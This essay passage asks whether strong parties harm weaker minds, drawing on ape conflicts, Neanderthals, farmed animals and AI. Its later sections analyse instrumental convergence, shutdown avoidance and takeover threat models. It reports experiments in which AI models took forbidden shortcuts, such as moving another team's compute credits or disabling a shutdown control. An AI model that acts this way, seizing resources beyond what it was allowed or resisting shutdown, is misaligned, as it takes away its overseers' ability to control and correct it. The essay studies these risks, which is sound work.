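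In December, a party of 27 chimpanzees came upon seven gorillas in a tree. The silverback climbed down and fled. Four male chimpanzees chased a mother gorilla, who escaped without her infant, and observers soon saw an adolescent chimpanzee holding the infant's body. One adult female chimpanzee ate most of it.

Competition for food fits the attacks better than hunting, an explanation that Southern and colleagues consider. Chimpanzees on a hunt usually search quietly and crowd round afterwards to beg for meat, but these chimpanzees barked and displayed long before the infants died, then mostly lost interest. Studies at Loango and two other sites found that the two species' diets overlap by 60 to 80 per cent. Both attacks happened when fruit was scarce and the overlap was high, whereas the two shared meals had taken place in April, when it was relatively low.

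The attacks also resembled the way chimpanzees treat rival chimpanzees. They happened at the edge of the territory, just after a patrol or at the start of a likely one. Adult males led them, and the chimpanzees greatly outnumbered the gorillas. If the chimpanzees did see the gorillas as rivals, the gorillas were in danger because they resembled chimpanzees in eating the same fruit. Strangeness is a poor explanation in any case, because gorillas were just as different from chimpanzees during the nine peaceful meetings.

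Two attacks are too few to settle the cause. If the lethal meetings had fallen at random among the eleven, there would have been only a 1 in 55 chance of their being the last two, so something had probably changed by 2019. It may have been the food supply or the presence of human observers. The chimpanzees were used to observers by then, but the gorillas were not. In December the silverback noticed the researchers and barked at them shortly before he fled, which left the mothers with less protection.

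The longest record of chimpanzees and gorillas living together comes from the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo, where researchers compiled observations from 1999 to 2020. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Study reports first evidence of social relationships between chimpanzees, gorillas*, the apes fed in the same tree in 34 per cent of the associations, and close together on different foods in another 18 per cent. Young apes sought out particular playmates of the other species. Some individuals crossed a whole group of the other species to reach one animal they knew, and ties lasted for years. Access to food seemed to partly explain why the species associated, but fear of leopards did not. Mongabay (2022) reported violent clashes, none of them fatal.

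The two species met peacefully at fruit trees at Goualougo, but competition for fruit may have led to conflict between them at Loango. Researchers follow apes closely at only a few sites, so they could easily miss killings elsewhere. *A multi-disciplinary comparison of great ape gut microbiota* reports that villagers in south-eastern Cameroon said they had once found a gorilla killed by a chimpanzee, and that the two species fight near fruiting trees. The account is second-hand and describes only one killing, but it is a reason not to assume that the peaceful encounters at Goualougo are typical.

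Gorillas also do not always treat outsiders as enemies. *The extent of western lowland gorilla social relationships within and between groups* notes that observers have found that neighbouring groups often tolerate or avoid each other, although biologists had expected this fruit-eating subspecies to fight over the best trees.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the hardest human case because they were a different kind of human and disappeared after modern humans met them. They had lived in Europe and western Asia for about 400,000 years and died out around 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread into Europe. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* puts the overlap in Europe at between 2,600 and 7,000 years. Other estimates run to 500 generations, or well over 10,000 years.

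During that time, and long before it, the two populations had children together. Space Daily's *We tend to think of Neanderthals as a species that went extinct* (2026) reports that Joshua Akey, a Princeton geneticist, found evidence of three waves of interbreeding over about 250,000 years. Akey argues that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry roughly 1 to 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA.

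DNA cannot show whether interbreeding between modern humans and Neanderthals was consensual, so it does not establish that relations were friendly, though interbreeding is often taken as a sign that they were. In Tasmania, for example, colonists abducted some Aboriginal women. The DNA does show that groups of modern humans raised at least some children of mixed parentage, since only children who survived to have children of their own could pass on Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans therefore did not always treat Neanderthal ancestry as a reason to kill or abandon a child.

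The genetic exchange between Neanderthals and modern humans looks one-sided. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) studied 27 Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France and found no sign of recent modern human ancestry, although several early modern humans had Neanderthal ancestors only a few generations back. Perhaps mixed children usually grew up among modern humans. But the pattern may only reflect when and where the two populations met, according to ScienceAlert. Dates from bone tools suggest that they never lived in Belgium at the same time. If so, Belgian Neanderthals are the wrong ones to search for mixed ancestry.

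Archaeologists have found little direct evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals, and no site where they clearly massacred them. A young Neanderthal man from Saint-Césaire in France had a skull fracture from a sharp implement, and a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a partly healed stab wound in a rib. Steven Churchill and colleagues (2009) tested stone points on animal carcasses and concluded that a light, thrown weapon could have caused the Shanidar wound. Modern humans probably had such weapons and Neanderthals probably did not, so a modern human could plausibly have caused it, but so could another Neanderthal or an accident.

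The clearest sign of violence against outsiders comes from a cave at Goyet in Belgium. *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe* (Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues, 2025) identifies at least six Neanderthals there, dating from 41,000 to 45,000 years ago. Four were women or adolescent girls, one was a child and another a newborn boy. Many of the bones have cut marks or breaks made to extract marrow, much like the horse and reindeer bones found with them. Chemical traces in the bones show that the dead came from elsewhere, and the women were short and lightly built for Neanderthals.

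Cosnefroy and colleagues drew groups of six at random from model populations, and the mix of ages and sexes found at Goyet came up less than 2 per cent of the time, so whoever ate these people probably chose them. Cut marks do not identify the butchers' species, but if modern humans had not yet reached the area, the butchers were Neanderthals too. The victims were both outsiders and physically weaker than most, so the evidence from Goyet does not show whether being outsiders or being weaker put them in danger.

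Other explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance involve no killing. The archaeologist April Nowell told Live Science that a 1.5 per cent fall in infant survival could have wiped them out within 2,000 years. Newcomers might have caused a decline of that size without attacking anyone, by taking some of the best game.

Neanderthals might also have declined for genetic reasons. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this, but both could be right. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, published in March, found that a single maternal lineage replaced the others in Europe after about 65,000 years ago. The geneticist Cosimo Posth said in Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* that the resulting lack of diversity may have contributed to their extinction. In June, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues reported that harmful mutations had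 not built up over time and that the Neanderthals they studied showed no sign of mating between close relatives. The March study used DNA that passes only from mothers to children, and late Neanderthals did have much less genetic diversity than people today. The June study shows only that their genetic health was not getting steadily worse. This weakens the idea that they were already dying out when modern humans arrived, so competition, climate or violence would have to account for more of the extinction.

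Some Neanderthals seem to have kept apart even from other Neanderthals. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* describes a man from southern France, nicknamed Thorin, whose population had been genetically isolated for 50,000 years. Nobody knows whether geography, preference or hostility kept it apart, but the DNA is at least as consistent with avoiding strangers as with attacking them. The Neanderthals' disappearance is therefore equally poor evidence for the claims that strong parties kill unfamiliar minds and that they live with them in peace.

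### Are people othering AI?

Most people find AI systems unfamiliar, see them as outsiders, and are unsure whether they have minds. Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that much of the fear of AI repeats an old mistake. People have often seen outsiders as barbarians, who may be clever but are "artless, soulless, and ruthless", respond only to force, and would kill or enslave us if they could. They conclude that we have to kill or enslave the barbarians first. Hanson thinks people reason this way when they want AI controlled so firmly that it could never think of defiance. He would treat AI more like a child, who may need discipline while immature but can eventually be free. He also warns that those who are treated as barbarians may start to behave like them.

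Hanson's main historical example, the false prediction about freed American slaves, holds up well. About four million people gained their freedom in the 1860s, and most of the violence that followed was against them. Britain freed some 800,000 people in its colonies from 1834, also without a massacre of former owners. Defenders of slavery could cite one real case, Haiti. In 1804, after the country won its independence, its leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists, and several thousand died. The killings followed years of war against a French army sent to restore French control and slavery, so they fit Hanson's warning about treating people as barbarians. They also show that fear of outsiders can be justified even when the people who are afraid are to blame for the danger.

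One of Hanson's readers, replying to an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, objected that people evolved to be wary of predators, parasites and hostile tribes for good reason, and would be right to treat AI as an enemy if it behaved like one of these. Another pointed out that children cannot become unimaginably smarter than their parents.

The objection about intelligence is more damaging. Freed slaves had far less power than their former owners, so the absence of revenge is weak evidence of how a much stronger party would act. Former owners also had some basis for predicting what freed people would want, because both were human. Hanson has to establish that AI will share enough of human culture to be similarly predictable, and a list of past prejudices cannot do that. The feeling that AI is alien cannot establish that it is dangerous either, because when people who fear every outsider are right,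 it is by accident. Evidence of what AI systems do when they have the chance to cause harm would help, but researchers would need to gather it for each system, since different systems may behave differently.

### Moral concern for artificial minds

When humans hold the power, othering endangers AI systems, if those systems have interests. Degroot asks what responsibilities people have to their "potential synthetic descendants". He notes that researchers can find patterns inside language models that correspond to concepts, much as they can find patterns of brain activity that correspond to ideas, so he thinks nobody should be too sure that chatbots do not think. Even if they never think as people do, he wants developers to stop treating alignment, the effort to give AI acceptable goals, as a way of enslaving machines and start treating it as a way of helping them understand what they are.

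Degroot's comparison with colonialism depends on machines becoming highly capable, but exploiting colonised people was wrong regardless of their capabilities, because they could suffer and had obvious needs, such as land and food. An internal pattern that represents hunger does not show that a model needs anything. His comparison works better as a warning about self-interest. Colonists had a financial reason to believe that the people they forced to work had lesser minds, and companies that sell the work of AI systems have a similar reason to believe that those systems have no minds. The companies may be right, but their financial interest makes them poor judges of the question.

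Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked about 2,400 people to compare the mental capacities of characters that included a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee and a robot. The answers varied along two dimensions: experience, such as feeling pain or hunger, and agency, such as planning and self-control. Participants saw the robot as having some agency but almost no experience, and their reluctance to harm a character depended mostly on how much experience they thought it had. People would therefore give little moral protection to an AI system that seems very capable but unfeeling, and they might also fear it.

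The best survey data show more concern than this suggests. Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. By 2023, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Yet 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. Fear and moral concern evidently coexist, and someone can support a ban partly for the AI's sake. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

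Familiarity may increase concern. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents and found that two thirds thought ChatGPT might have some conscious experience. Those who used it more often tended to attribute more experience to it. Using ChatGPT may have led them to do so, but people who already thought it had a mind may also have enjoyed using it more.

How people treat a machine may differ from what they say in surveys. Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu (2008) adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments by asking volunteers to give electric shocks to a robot. The volunteers had fewer qualms than people usually have about shocking a person, which is hardly cruel if the robot feels nothing. But when Bartneck and Hu asked other volunteers to destroy a small robot with a hammer, how intelligently it had behaved affected how destructive they were. The robot had no more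 capacity to suffer when it behaved intelligently, so the volunteers were responding to the appearance of a mind.

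## Harm to the weak without aggression

Most of the harm people now do to weaker minds involves no hostility. A shopper who buys chicken doesn't see hens as enemies, and may have no opinion about what they feel. The argument's conclusion could therefore be true even if its premises about aggression are false.

### Hostility, use and displacement

The strong can harm the weak in three main ways. Harm through hostility happens when the strong party wants to hurt, defeat or remove the weak, usually because it sees them as rivals or a threat. Harm through use happens when it wants something the weak can supply, such as meat or labour, and hurts them in getting it. Harm through displacement happens when it wants something else, such as land, and takes what the weak need to live. Neglect is similar to displacement, except that the weak already depend on the strong, who stop providing for them.

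One way to tell the routes apart is to ask how the strong party would react if the weak disappeared overnight. A hostile party would be pleased, a party that used them would have lost something, and a party that was displacing them might not notice.

People have caused extinctions out of hostility, but also without it, by hunting animals for products or building over their habitat. Farmers in Tasmania blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, for killing sheep, and the government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead ones between 1888 and 1909. Hunters killed the great auk, a flightless seabird, for its meat, oil and feathers. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on sand dunes in San Francisco and disappeared in the early 1940s, after the city had spread over most of the dunes.

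One event can also cause harm in several ways. In Tasmania, displacement led to war, and most of the exiled survivors then died in poor conditions.

### Farmed animals

People slaughtered more than 85.4 billion land animals in 2023, or over ten for each person alive. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* bases this figure on data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. The number slaughtered rose 1.79 per cent from the year before, while the human population grew 0.88 per cent. Our World in Data (2024) notes that such totals omit the male chicks that egg producers kill. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay puts the total including fish at 1.2 trillion or more a year, but this is a very rough estimate because the industry records fish by weight.

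Most land animals killed for food are chickens, largely because chicken is cheap to produce. *From pork to poultry* explains that chickens turn feed into meat efficiently, reproduce quickly and need little land. Many governments also favour poultry because it causes lower emissions than beef, and health officials advise people to eat less red meat. These aims are reasonable, but replacing beef with chicken greatly increases the number of animals killed. A beef carcass weighs more than 200 kilograms and a chicken carcass less than two, so it takes over a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow. Someone who switches from beef to chicken to reduce emissions will cause more deaths without wishing chickens any harm.

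Competition between producers then makes crowding more common. Suppose a farmer can raise a chicken for $3 in a crowded shed or for $4 with more room, and supermarkets pay $3.20. A farmer who gives the birds more room loses 80 cents on each one and eventually goes out of business, even if he cares about chickens. The farmers who remain crowd their birds. Shoppers see only the price, and each shopper's effect on the industry is tiny.

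Prices also weaken the effect of individual restraint. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011) that when a person gives up a pound of chicken, production falls by only about three quarters of a pound. The drop in demand lowers the price slightly, so other people buy more.

Evolved aggression explains little of the slaughter of farmed animals. Slaughter counts as proactive aggression because it is planned and done for gain, but hens are not rivals like the neighbours that chimpanzees kill. An inherited taste for meat is a better candidate for the biological part of the explanation, but it cannot account for the continuous rise in slaughter over the past 60 years. Human genes have hardly changed in that time, while incomes, feed and refrigeration have. Aggression may explain why some slaughterhouse workers beat animals, but the industry would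 kill just as many if every worker were gentle.

However, some evidence suggests that a wish for dominance may make people more comfortable with using animals. Kristof Dhont and Gordon Hodson (2014) found that Belgian adults who favoured hierarchy between social groups tended to eat more meat and to be more accepting of animal exploitation. But when Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave students either dried beef or nuts to eat, those who ate the beef then expressed less moral concern for animals. If that result holds up, people come to think less of animals partly because they eat them.

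### Extinction by displacement

Farming also harms animals that nobody eats. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) reports that farmers harvested 1.5 billion hectares of the main crops in 2024, 197 million more than in 2010, an increase about the size of Mexico. Part of the increase comes from harvesting the same fields more often, so it overstates how much wild land farmers cleared. In 2019, IPBES, a United Nations-backed panel of scientists, estimated that around a million species were at risk of extinction and concluded that changes in land use were doing the most damage to nature on land.

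Ecologists often estimate how many species habitat destruction will eliminate with the species-area relationship, S = cAᶻ, where S is the number of species in a habitat of area A, and c and z are constants. With z at 0.25, a typical value, destroying half of a habitat eventually eliminates about 16 per cent of its species, and destroying nine tenths eliminates about 44 per cent. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell (2011) showed that this method overestimates extinctions, because people have to destroy more land to eliminate a species than they have to search to find it. Ecologists still agree that habitat destruction causes extinctions. A farmer who clears a forest to grow soybeans can wipe out a beetle species without knowing it existed.

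Orangutans are a harder case because they are intelligent, familiar and popular. Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated that Borneo lost more than 100,000 of them between 1999 and 2015. Numbers fell fastest where people had cleared the forest, often for plantations, but more orangutans disappeared from forest that was still standing, where the researchers suspected people were killing them. Some villagers kill orangutans for food, out of fear, or because the apes eat their crops. Displacement can lead to hostility because orangutans that have lost their food supply go into people's gardens, where they are seen as pests.

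### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

People who dismiss fears of an AI takeover usually imagine a hostile AI. Steven Pinker told Big Think that such fears project an "alpha male's psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, whatever those goals are. He argues that the intelligence people know best, their own, came from natural selection, a competitive process that often also produces a craving for power, but that engineers don't need to build this craving into an intelligent machine. He cites women as an example of highly intelligent beings without megalomaniac tendencies.

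Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that humans confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped violent primates gain status and reproduce, but that it no more creates that drive "than horns do". Their examples include female Asian elephants, which are clever and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone. They also argue that AI had no need to develop a survival instinct because it did not evolve by natural selection. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, LeCun has since added that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.

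Some of their examples are weaker than others. Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish (2020) found that European states between 1480 and 1913 were more likely to be at war under queens than under kings, so Pinker's point about women needs qualifying. But one intelligent animal that doesn't seek dominance, such as the orangutan, is enough to show that intelligence can exist without a desire to dominate. The argument therefore seriously weakens premise 5 for AI, because nobody can assume that a machine wants to dominate just because clever primates often do.

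A machine without aggressive drives could still harm people. If intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals, it doesn't make the machine kind. A chicken farmer may have no urge to dominate chickens and still kill them. Pinker relies on safeguards for the remaining risk and compares them to the airbags and bumpers in cars. But car makers added airbags after decades of fatal crashes, which they could study one at a time. People might not be able to correct a first failure with a machine that had become much more powerful than they were.

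### Why almost any goal needs resources

The best-known reply to Pinker and LeCun is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later combined this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. That thesis is close to Pinker's own view of intelligence.

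The argument from there to human harm has five steps.

1. An AI system has some goal, and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. Continued operation and resources such as energy, money and computing power help with almost any goal.
3. The system therefore has a reason to secure them, even if nobody gave it a desire for survival or power.
4. People control many of these resources and can switch the system off.
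5. If the system can overpower people at little risk, and its goal gives little weight to their interests, it will take the resources and prevent the shutdown.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gave a toy example of harm without aggression in a public exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. A human might switch it off first, but the robot has a button that would switch off the human. Pressing the button is the best plan for getting the coffee, and it involves "no hatred, no desire for power".

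Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the human will switch it off with probability q. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − q and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses whenever q is above zero. Zador objected that other people would retaliate, so let r be the probability that they stop the robot after it presses. LeCun objected that only a fool would build such a machine without safeguards, so let h be a penalty in its objective for harming a person. Pressing is now worth 1 − r − h, and the robot presses only if q is greater than r + h. If q is 1 per cent, a penalty slightly above 0.01 is enough to protect the human, even if r is zero.

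LeCun is right that a simple safeguard works in the example, but r and h are both less dependable outside it. Retaliation deters only a robot that people can still defeat, so r falls towards zero as the robot becomes superior. The penalty h covers only the harms its designers described. Zador suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a force field round its off switch and leave everyone alive. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

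LeCun also said that the robot would lose its reason to protect itself once it had brought the coffee. That is true of errands, but many useful goals, such as making money on the stock market, have no natural end. He suggested using a second machine to neutralise a dangerous one, but this would help only if the second machine was safe. He was more persuasive when he pointed out that societies have long used laws to correct the objectives of powerful organisations.

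LeCun's example of correcting a bad objective was Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The case supports both of them, because competent engineers do choose bad objectives but can replace them while they still control the system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting objectives right, but Russell would not. If failure killed all eight billion people, a 0.1 per cent chance of failure would mean eight million expected deaths.

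### Do most goals favour seeking power?

Recent critics accept that power is useful but doubt that this predicts much about behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that others tend to treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He says that money would help with most of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

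Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) had tried to close part of this gap with a proof. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which is a single permanent state, or enter a room with three other states and stay in whichever it values most. If its goal assigns values to the four states at random, the best state will be in the room three times out of four, so most random goals favour avoiding shutdown. They proved more generally that if one option leads to more possible futures than another, swapping the values of states around will favour the option with more futures at least as often as the other.

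One of Thorstad's objections replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a sealed region of many harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland had 97 states and the room had three, the same counting would imply that 97 per cent of random goals favour going to Dreamland and staying there for ever. Engineers would then have an easy fix if the number of states were a good guide to what an agent wants. It seems to be a poor guide, because an agent that wants coffee delivered will not care how many states Dreamland has. The objection damages the proof but does not affect Russell's reasoning, because the coffee robot's goal concerns the world outside Dreamland.

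Thorstad also objects that an AI's goals are not random. A man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her does not have that preference merely by luck, and the same might be true of a well-trained AI. He offers as evidence that GPT-4o, by then an outdated model, refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than Russell's robot would, but weak evidence about what a much more powerful system would do, because the model had nothing to gain or lose by its answer.

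Even random goals support only part of Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that a rational agent with random desires would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open. He found no such bias towards acquiring resources or improving itself. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject goal preservation as an instrumental goal, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to pursue any goal it still has. They may be right that giving up a goal would not be irrational, but an agent that judges every future by its present goal would still have a reason to keep it.

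*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers the most useful result for a forecast about superior parties. It treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position extends that range in every direction, an agent with random goals will almost certainly prefer it. But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and in those cases power may not predict anything about the agent's choice.

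Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 per cent chance, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose the first position, because it can then be certain of avoiding that outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest will choose the second, because its chance of success is then 25 per cent instead of 11 per cent. We therefore can't predict which position an agent will seek unless we know which kind of agent it is.

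The uncertainty shrinks when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can achieve almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to better predict the behavior of an AI with an overwhelming lead than that of an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky. He also notes that one agent's gain in power need not reduce another's, although it often will when they want different things. The critics' arguments are thus weakest in the case the argument about superiority describes, where one agent is far more powerful than the others.

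*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids relying on random goals by treating people's ability to override an AI as a hindrance to whatever the AI is doing. It concedes that without knowing how large the hindrance is, the argument yields "an incentive, not a prediction", which is also a fair description of instrumental convergence in general.

Thorstad's comparison with robbery is reassuring about harms that an agent recognises as wrong. But most people who would never rob a bank still buy cheap chicken. Their other values do not protect chickens, because people give chickens' interests too little weight.

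### Shortcuts in simulated offices

Experiments can test the incentive on a small scale. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten AI models routine jobs on simulated office computers. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as moving cloud-computing credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The jobs came in eight versions, most of which prohibited the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent).

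Models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved procedure was available, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked that procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In versions that permitted the shortcut, models used it less often if it did not help with the job. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

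These results fit harm through use better than hostility, since the models that took the credits showed no sign of wanting to hurt the other team. The incentive alone did not determine the behaviour, since two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. The jobs were short and the stakes low, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a system would do if it could gain a great deal of power.

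Training towards a goal does not necessarily lead to a steady increase in power-seeking either. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one small model at 16 points in its training, which included a long stage that rewarded correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics. The 76 prompts covered themes such as evading shutdown and copying itself. The share of worrying responses rose from 25 per cent at the first point to 46 per cent early in the reward stage, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. The peak is doubtful because the two AI judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the responses there, and the test measured what the model wrote, not what it did. The fall is still hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more optimisation brings more power-seeking.

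### Neglect without a power-seeking machine

People could also lose out to AI systems that never seek power. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) warns that humanity might lose control gradually as well as through a rogue AI. Governments and companies now depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. If machines did all that work more cheaply, that reason would weaken, and land and electricity might go to whatever used them most profitably.

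The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, because tractors and cars had replaced them. Most owners no longer found horses worth the cost of feed, so they bred fewer and sent many to slaughter, without any hostility toward them. People start from a much better position than horses did, since they own the land and the machines and can vote on what happens to both. How well those rights would protect people depends on whether they still hold against a party strong enough to ignore them.

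## Norms and institutions that restrain the strong

A right protects its holder only if somebody enforces it or the strong choose to respect it. According to premise 4, weaker or unfamiliar minds can count on neither, because the norms that restrain a group's members do not cover how they treat outsiders. Norms do restrain strong individuals within groups, but largely by a method that does not protect outsiders.

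### How groups restrain their own bullies

Nomadic foragers usually have no chief who can give orders, even though the African apes have marked dominance hierarchies, as do people who live in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) argued that foragers keep themselves equal on purpose, with followers dominating anyone who becomes too bossy. His later book, *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 2001), develops the idea that the weak can combine to dominate the strong. Each person in such a band may want to dominate the others, but wants even more to avoid being dominated.

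Bands usually begin with ridicule and criticism, and move on to disobedience, expulsion or killing if those fail. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded both extremes among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. When a hunter made a large kill, his companions complained about how thin the animal was, to stop him from thinking himself a big man. After a man called /Twi killed three people, the community ambushed him, shot him with poisoned arrows and stabbed his body with spears.

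/Twi's neighbours restrained him because together they were far stronger than he was. This is the same imbalance of power, used here against a member of the group. Such restraint protects people who can join the coalition or have friends in it, but it does not limit what the coalition does to anyone else.

Wrangham thinks such killings changed human biology. When breeders select foxes or mink only for tameness, the animals also tend to develop a set of physical changes known as the domestication syndrome. Humans have several of the same traits, including shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller differences between the sexes. The earliest known fossils from the *Homo sapiens* lineage, found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have short faces and small teeth. Wrangham concludes that selection against reactive aggression began shortly before 300,000 years ago.

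Wrangham compares nine explanations for why humans became less aggressive and rejects most of them because they don't account for what stopped a violent man from getting his way. Women may have preferred gentler mates, but a violent man could coerce them. Hunters may have refused to work with a bully, but he could take their food, as a male lion feeds on what the females kill. Spears would have made him easier to kill, but other human species also had spears and show no sign of domestication. Wrangham settles on language, because it allowed several men to plan a killing by agreeing on a victim, a time and a place. Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among nomadic foragers on every continent, and bullies were common victims.

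Nobody knows how often such executions happened, but they would not have needed to be common. 300,000 years is about 12,000 generations. In a simple model, a gene variant whose carriers left 0.1 per cent fewer offspring than other people would fall from 90 per cent of the population to under 0.01 per cent in that time. The hypothesis has more trouble with two other requirements, that the victims' tempers were partly heritable and that the executions reduced the number of children they left. Wrangham also grants that the supposed syndrome might be a series of unrelated changes.

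Planned aggression could survive this process because the executioners depended on it. They chose a moment when the victim could not fight back, so they faced almost no risk in killing him.

### Concern for those who cannot retaliate

Most evolutionary explanations of kindness identify a benefit to the kind individual's genes. Parents who feed their children help copies of their own genes survive. People who share food with a neighbour may get food back later, and a reputation for generosity attracts partners. Even selfish people have a reason to behave well if others might unite against them. None of these explains why the strong would protect an unrelated being that can neither help nor hurt them.

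Some people campaign against cruelty to animals, care for severely disabled strangers and worry about people who won't be born for centuries. Buchanan and Powell argue that such concern is an anomaly for evoconservatives, who think evolution has left human moral concern permanently narrow. If selection had fixed concern on useful cooperators alone, modern moralities that protect any person, or any creature that can suffer, should not exist. Buchanan and Powell infer that culture can extend concern well beyond what selection favoured.

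An evolutionary psychologist could answer that such concern is a by-product of feelings that evolved for the care of human infants. Those feelings may also respond to a seal pup's large eyes, though nobody gains from saving the seal. This explanation is plausible for seals, but less so for future generations, whose faces we cannot see. Even if it is right, most of Buchanan and Powell's argument stands, because an emotion that people can feel for a seal is not confined to their own group. Buchanan and Powell have shown that wide concern is possible, though they accept that it is fragile.

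The philosopher Hanno Sauer thinks this fragility supports most of the pessimists' case. On Buchanan and Powell's account, people extend moral concern when life is safe and prosperous. But Sauer (2019) points out in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle* that moral concern is most needed where people are poor and at war, which is where the account predicts the least of it. He offers two ways around the problem that don't require people to become more benevolent.

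One way to restrain the strong is to change what disgusts or shames them. Empathy is weak and favours friends and family, whereas people can learn to be disgusted by almost anything, and can stop. Some people who give up meat for moral reasons come to find its smell revolting. Foot-binding in China lasted for centuries because families were ashamed not to do it, then disappeared within about a generation. Relying on disgust is risky, though, since the Nazis also found it easy to redirect, and propagandists have probably used it against outsiders more often than reformers have used it to protect them.

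Sauer also suggests relying on institutions that work regardless of what people feel. He compares morality with knowledge. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, but people reached the moon because science let them pool and store what they learned. Markets similarly get millions of strangers to cooperate without caring about one another, and elections give ambitious politicians a reason to serve the majority.

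These examples protect people who have something to sell or a vote to cast. A hen has neither, and the market in chicken is efficient partly because the price leaves out her suffering. Sauer's institutions therefore help least in the cases where concern for the weak was most puzzling. Those who cannot bargain get protection only if some of the strong want it enough to impose it on the rest.

### Adding a sanction to the model

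In the earlier model of whether to attack, trade or leave alone, attacking was worth pV − c, the expected prize minus the losses from the attack. A norm reduces this to pV − c − S, where S is the further loss from punishment by third parties, lost reputation and the attacker's own guilt.

With a large lead, attacking was worth 94 and trading 30, so the strong party attacked. A sanction S of 80 reduces the value of attacking to 14, which makes trade the better choice. Any S above 64 is enough to do this, but if the weak had nothing to trade, S would have to exceed 94. The weak cannot impose the sanction themselves, because c already includes any harm they can do by resisting, so it must come from others among the strong or from conscience.

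S depends on both the written penalty and the attacker's chance of escaping it. If a court imposes a penalty of 80 after only one attack in ten, the expected sanction is 8, and attacking is worth 86. In Tasmania the governor threatened to hang colonists who murdered Aboriginal people, but the courts never hanged any for it, so S was close to zero on the frontier. Conscience can restrain attackers even when there are no witnesses.

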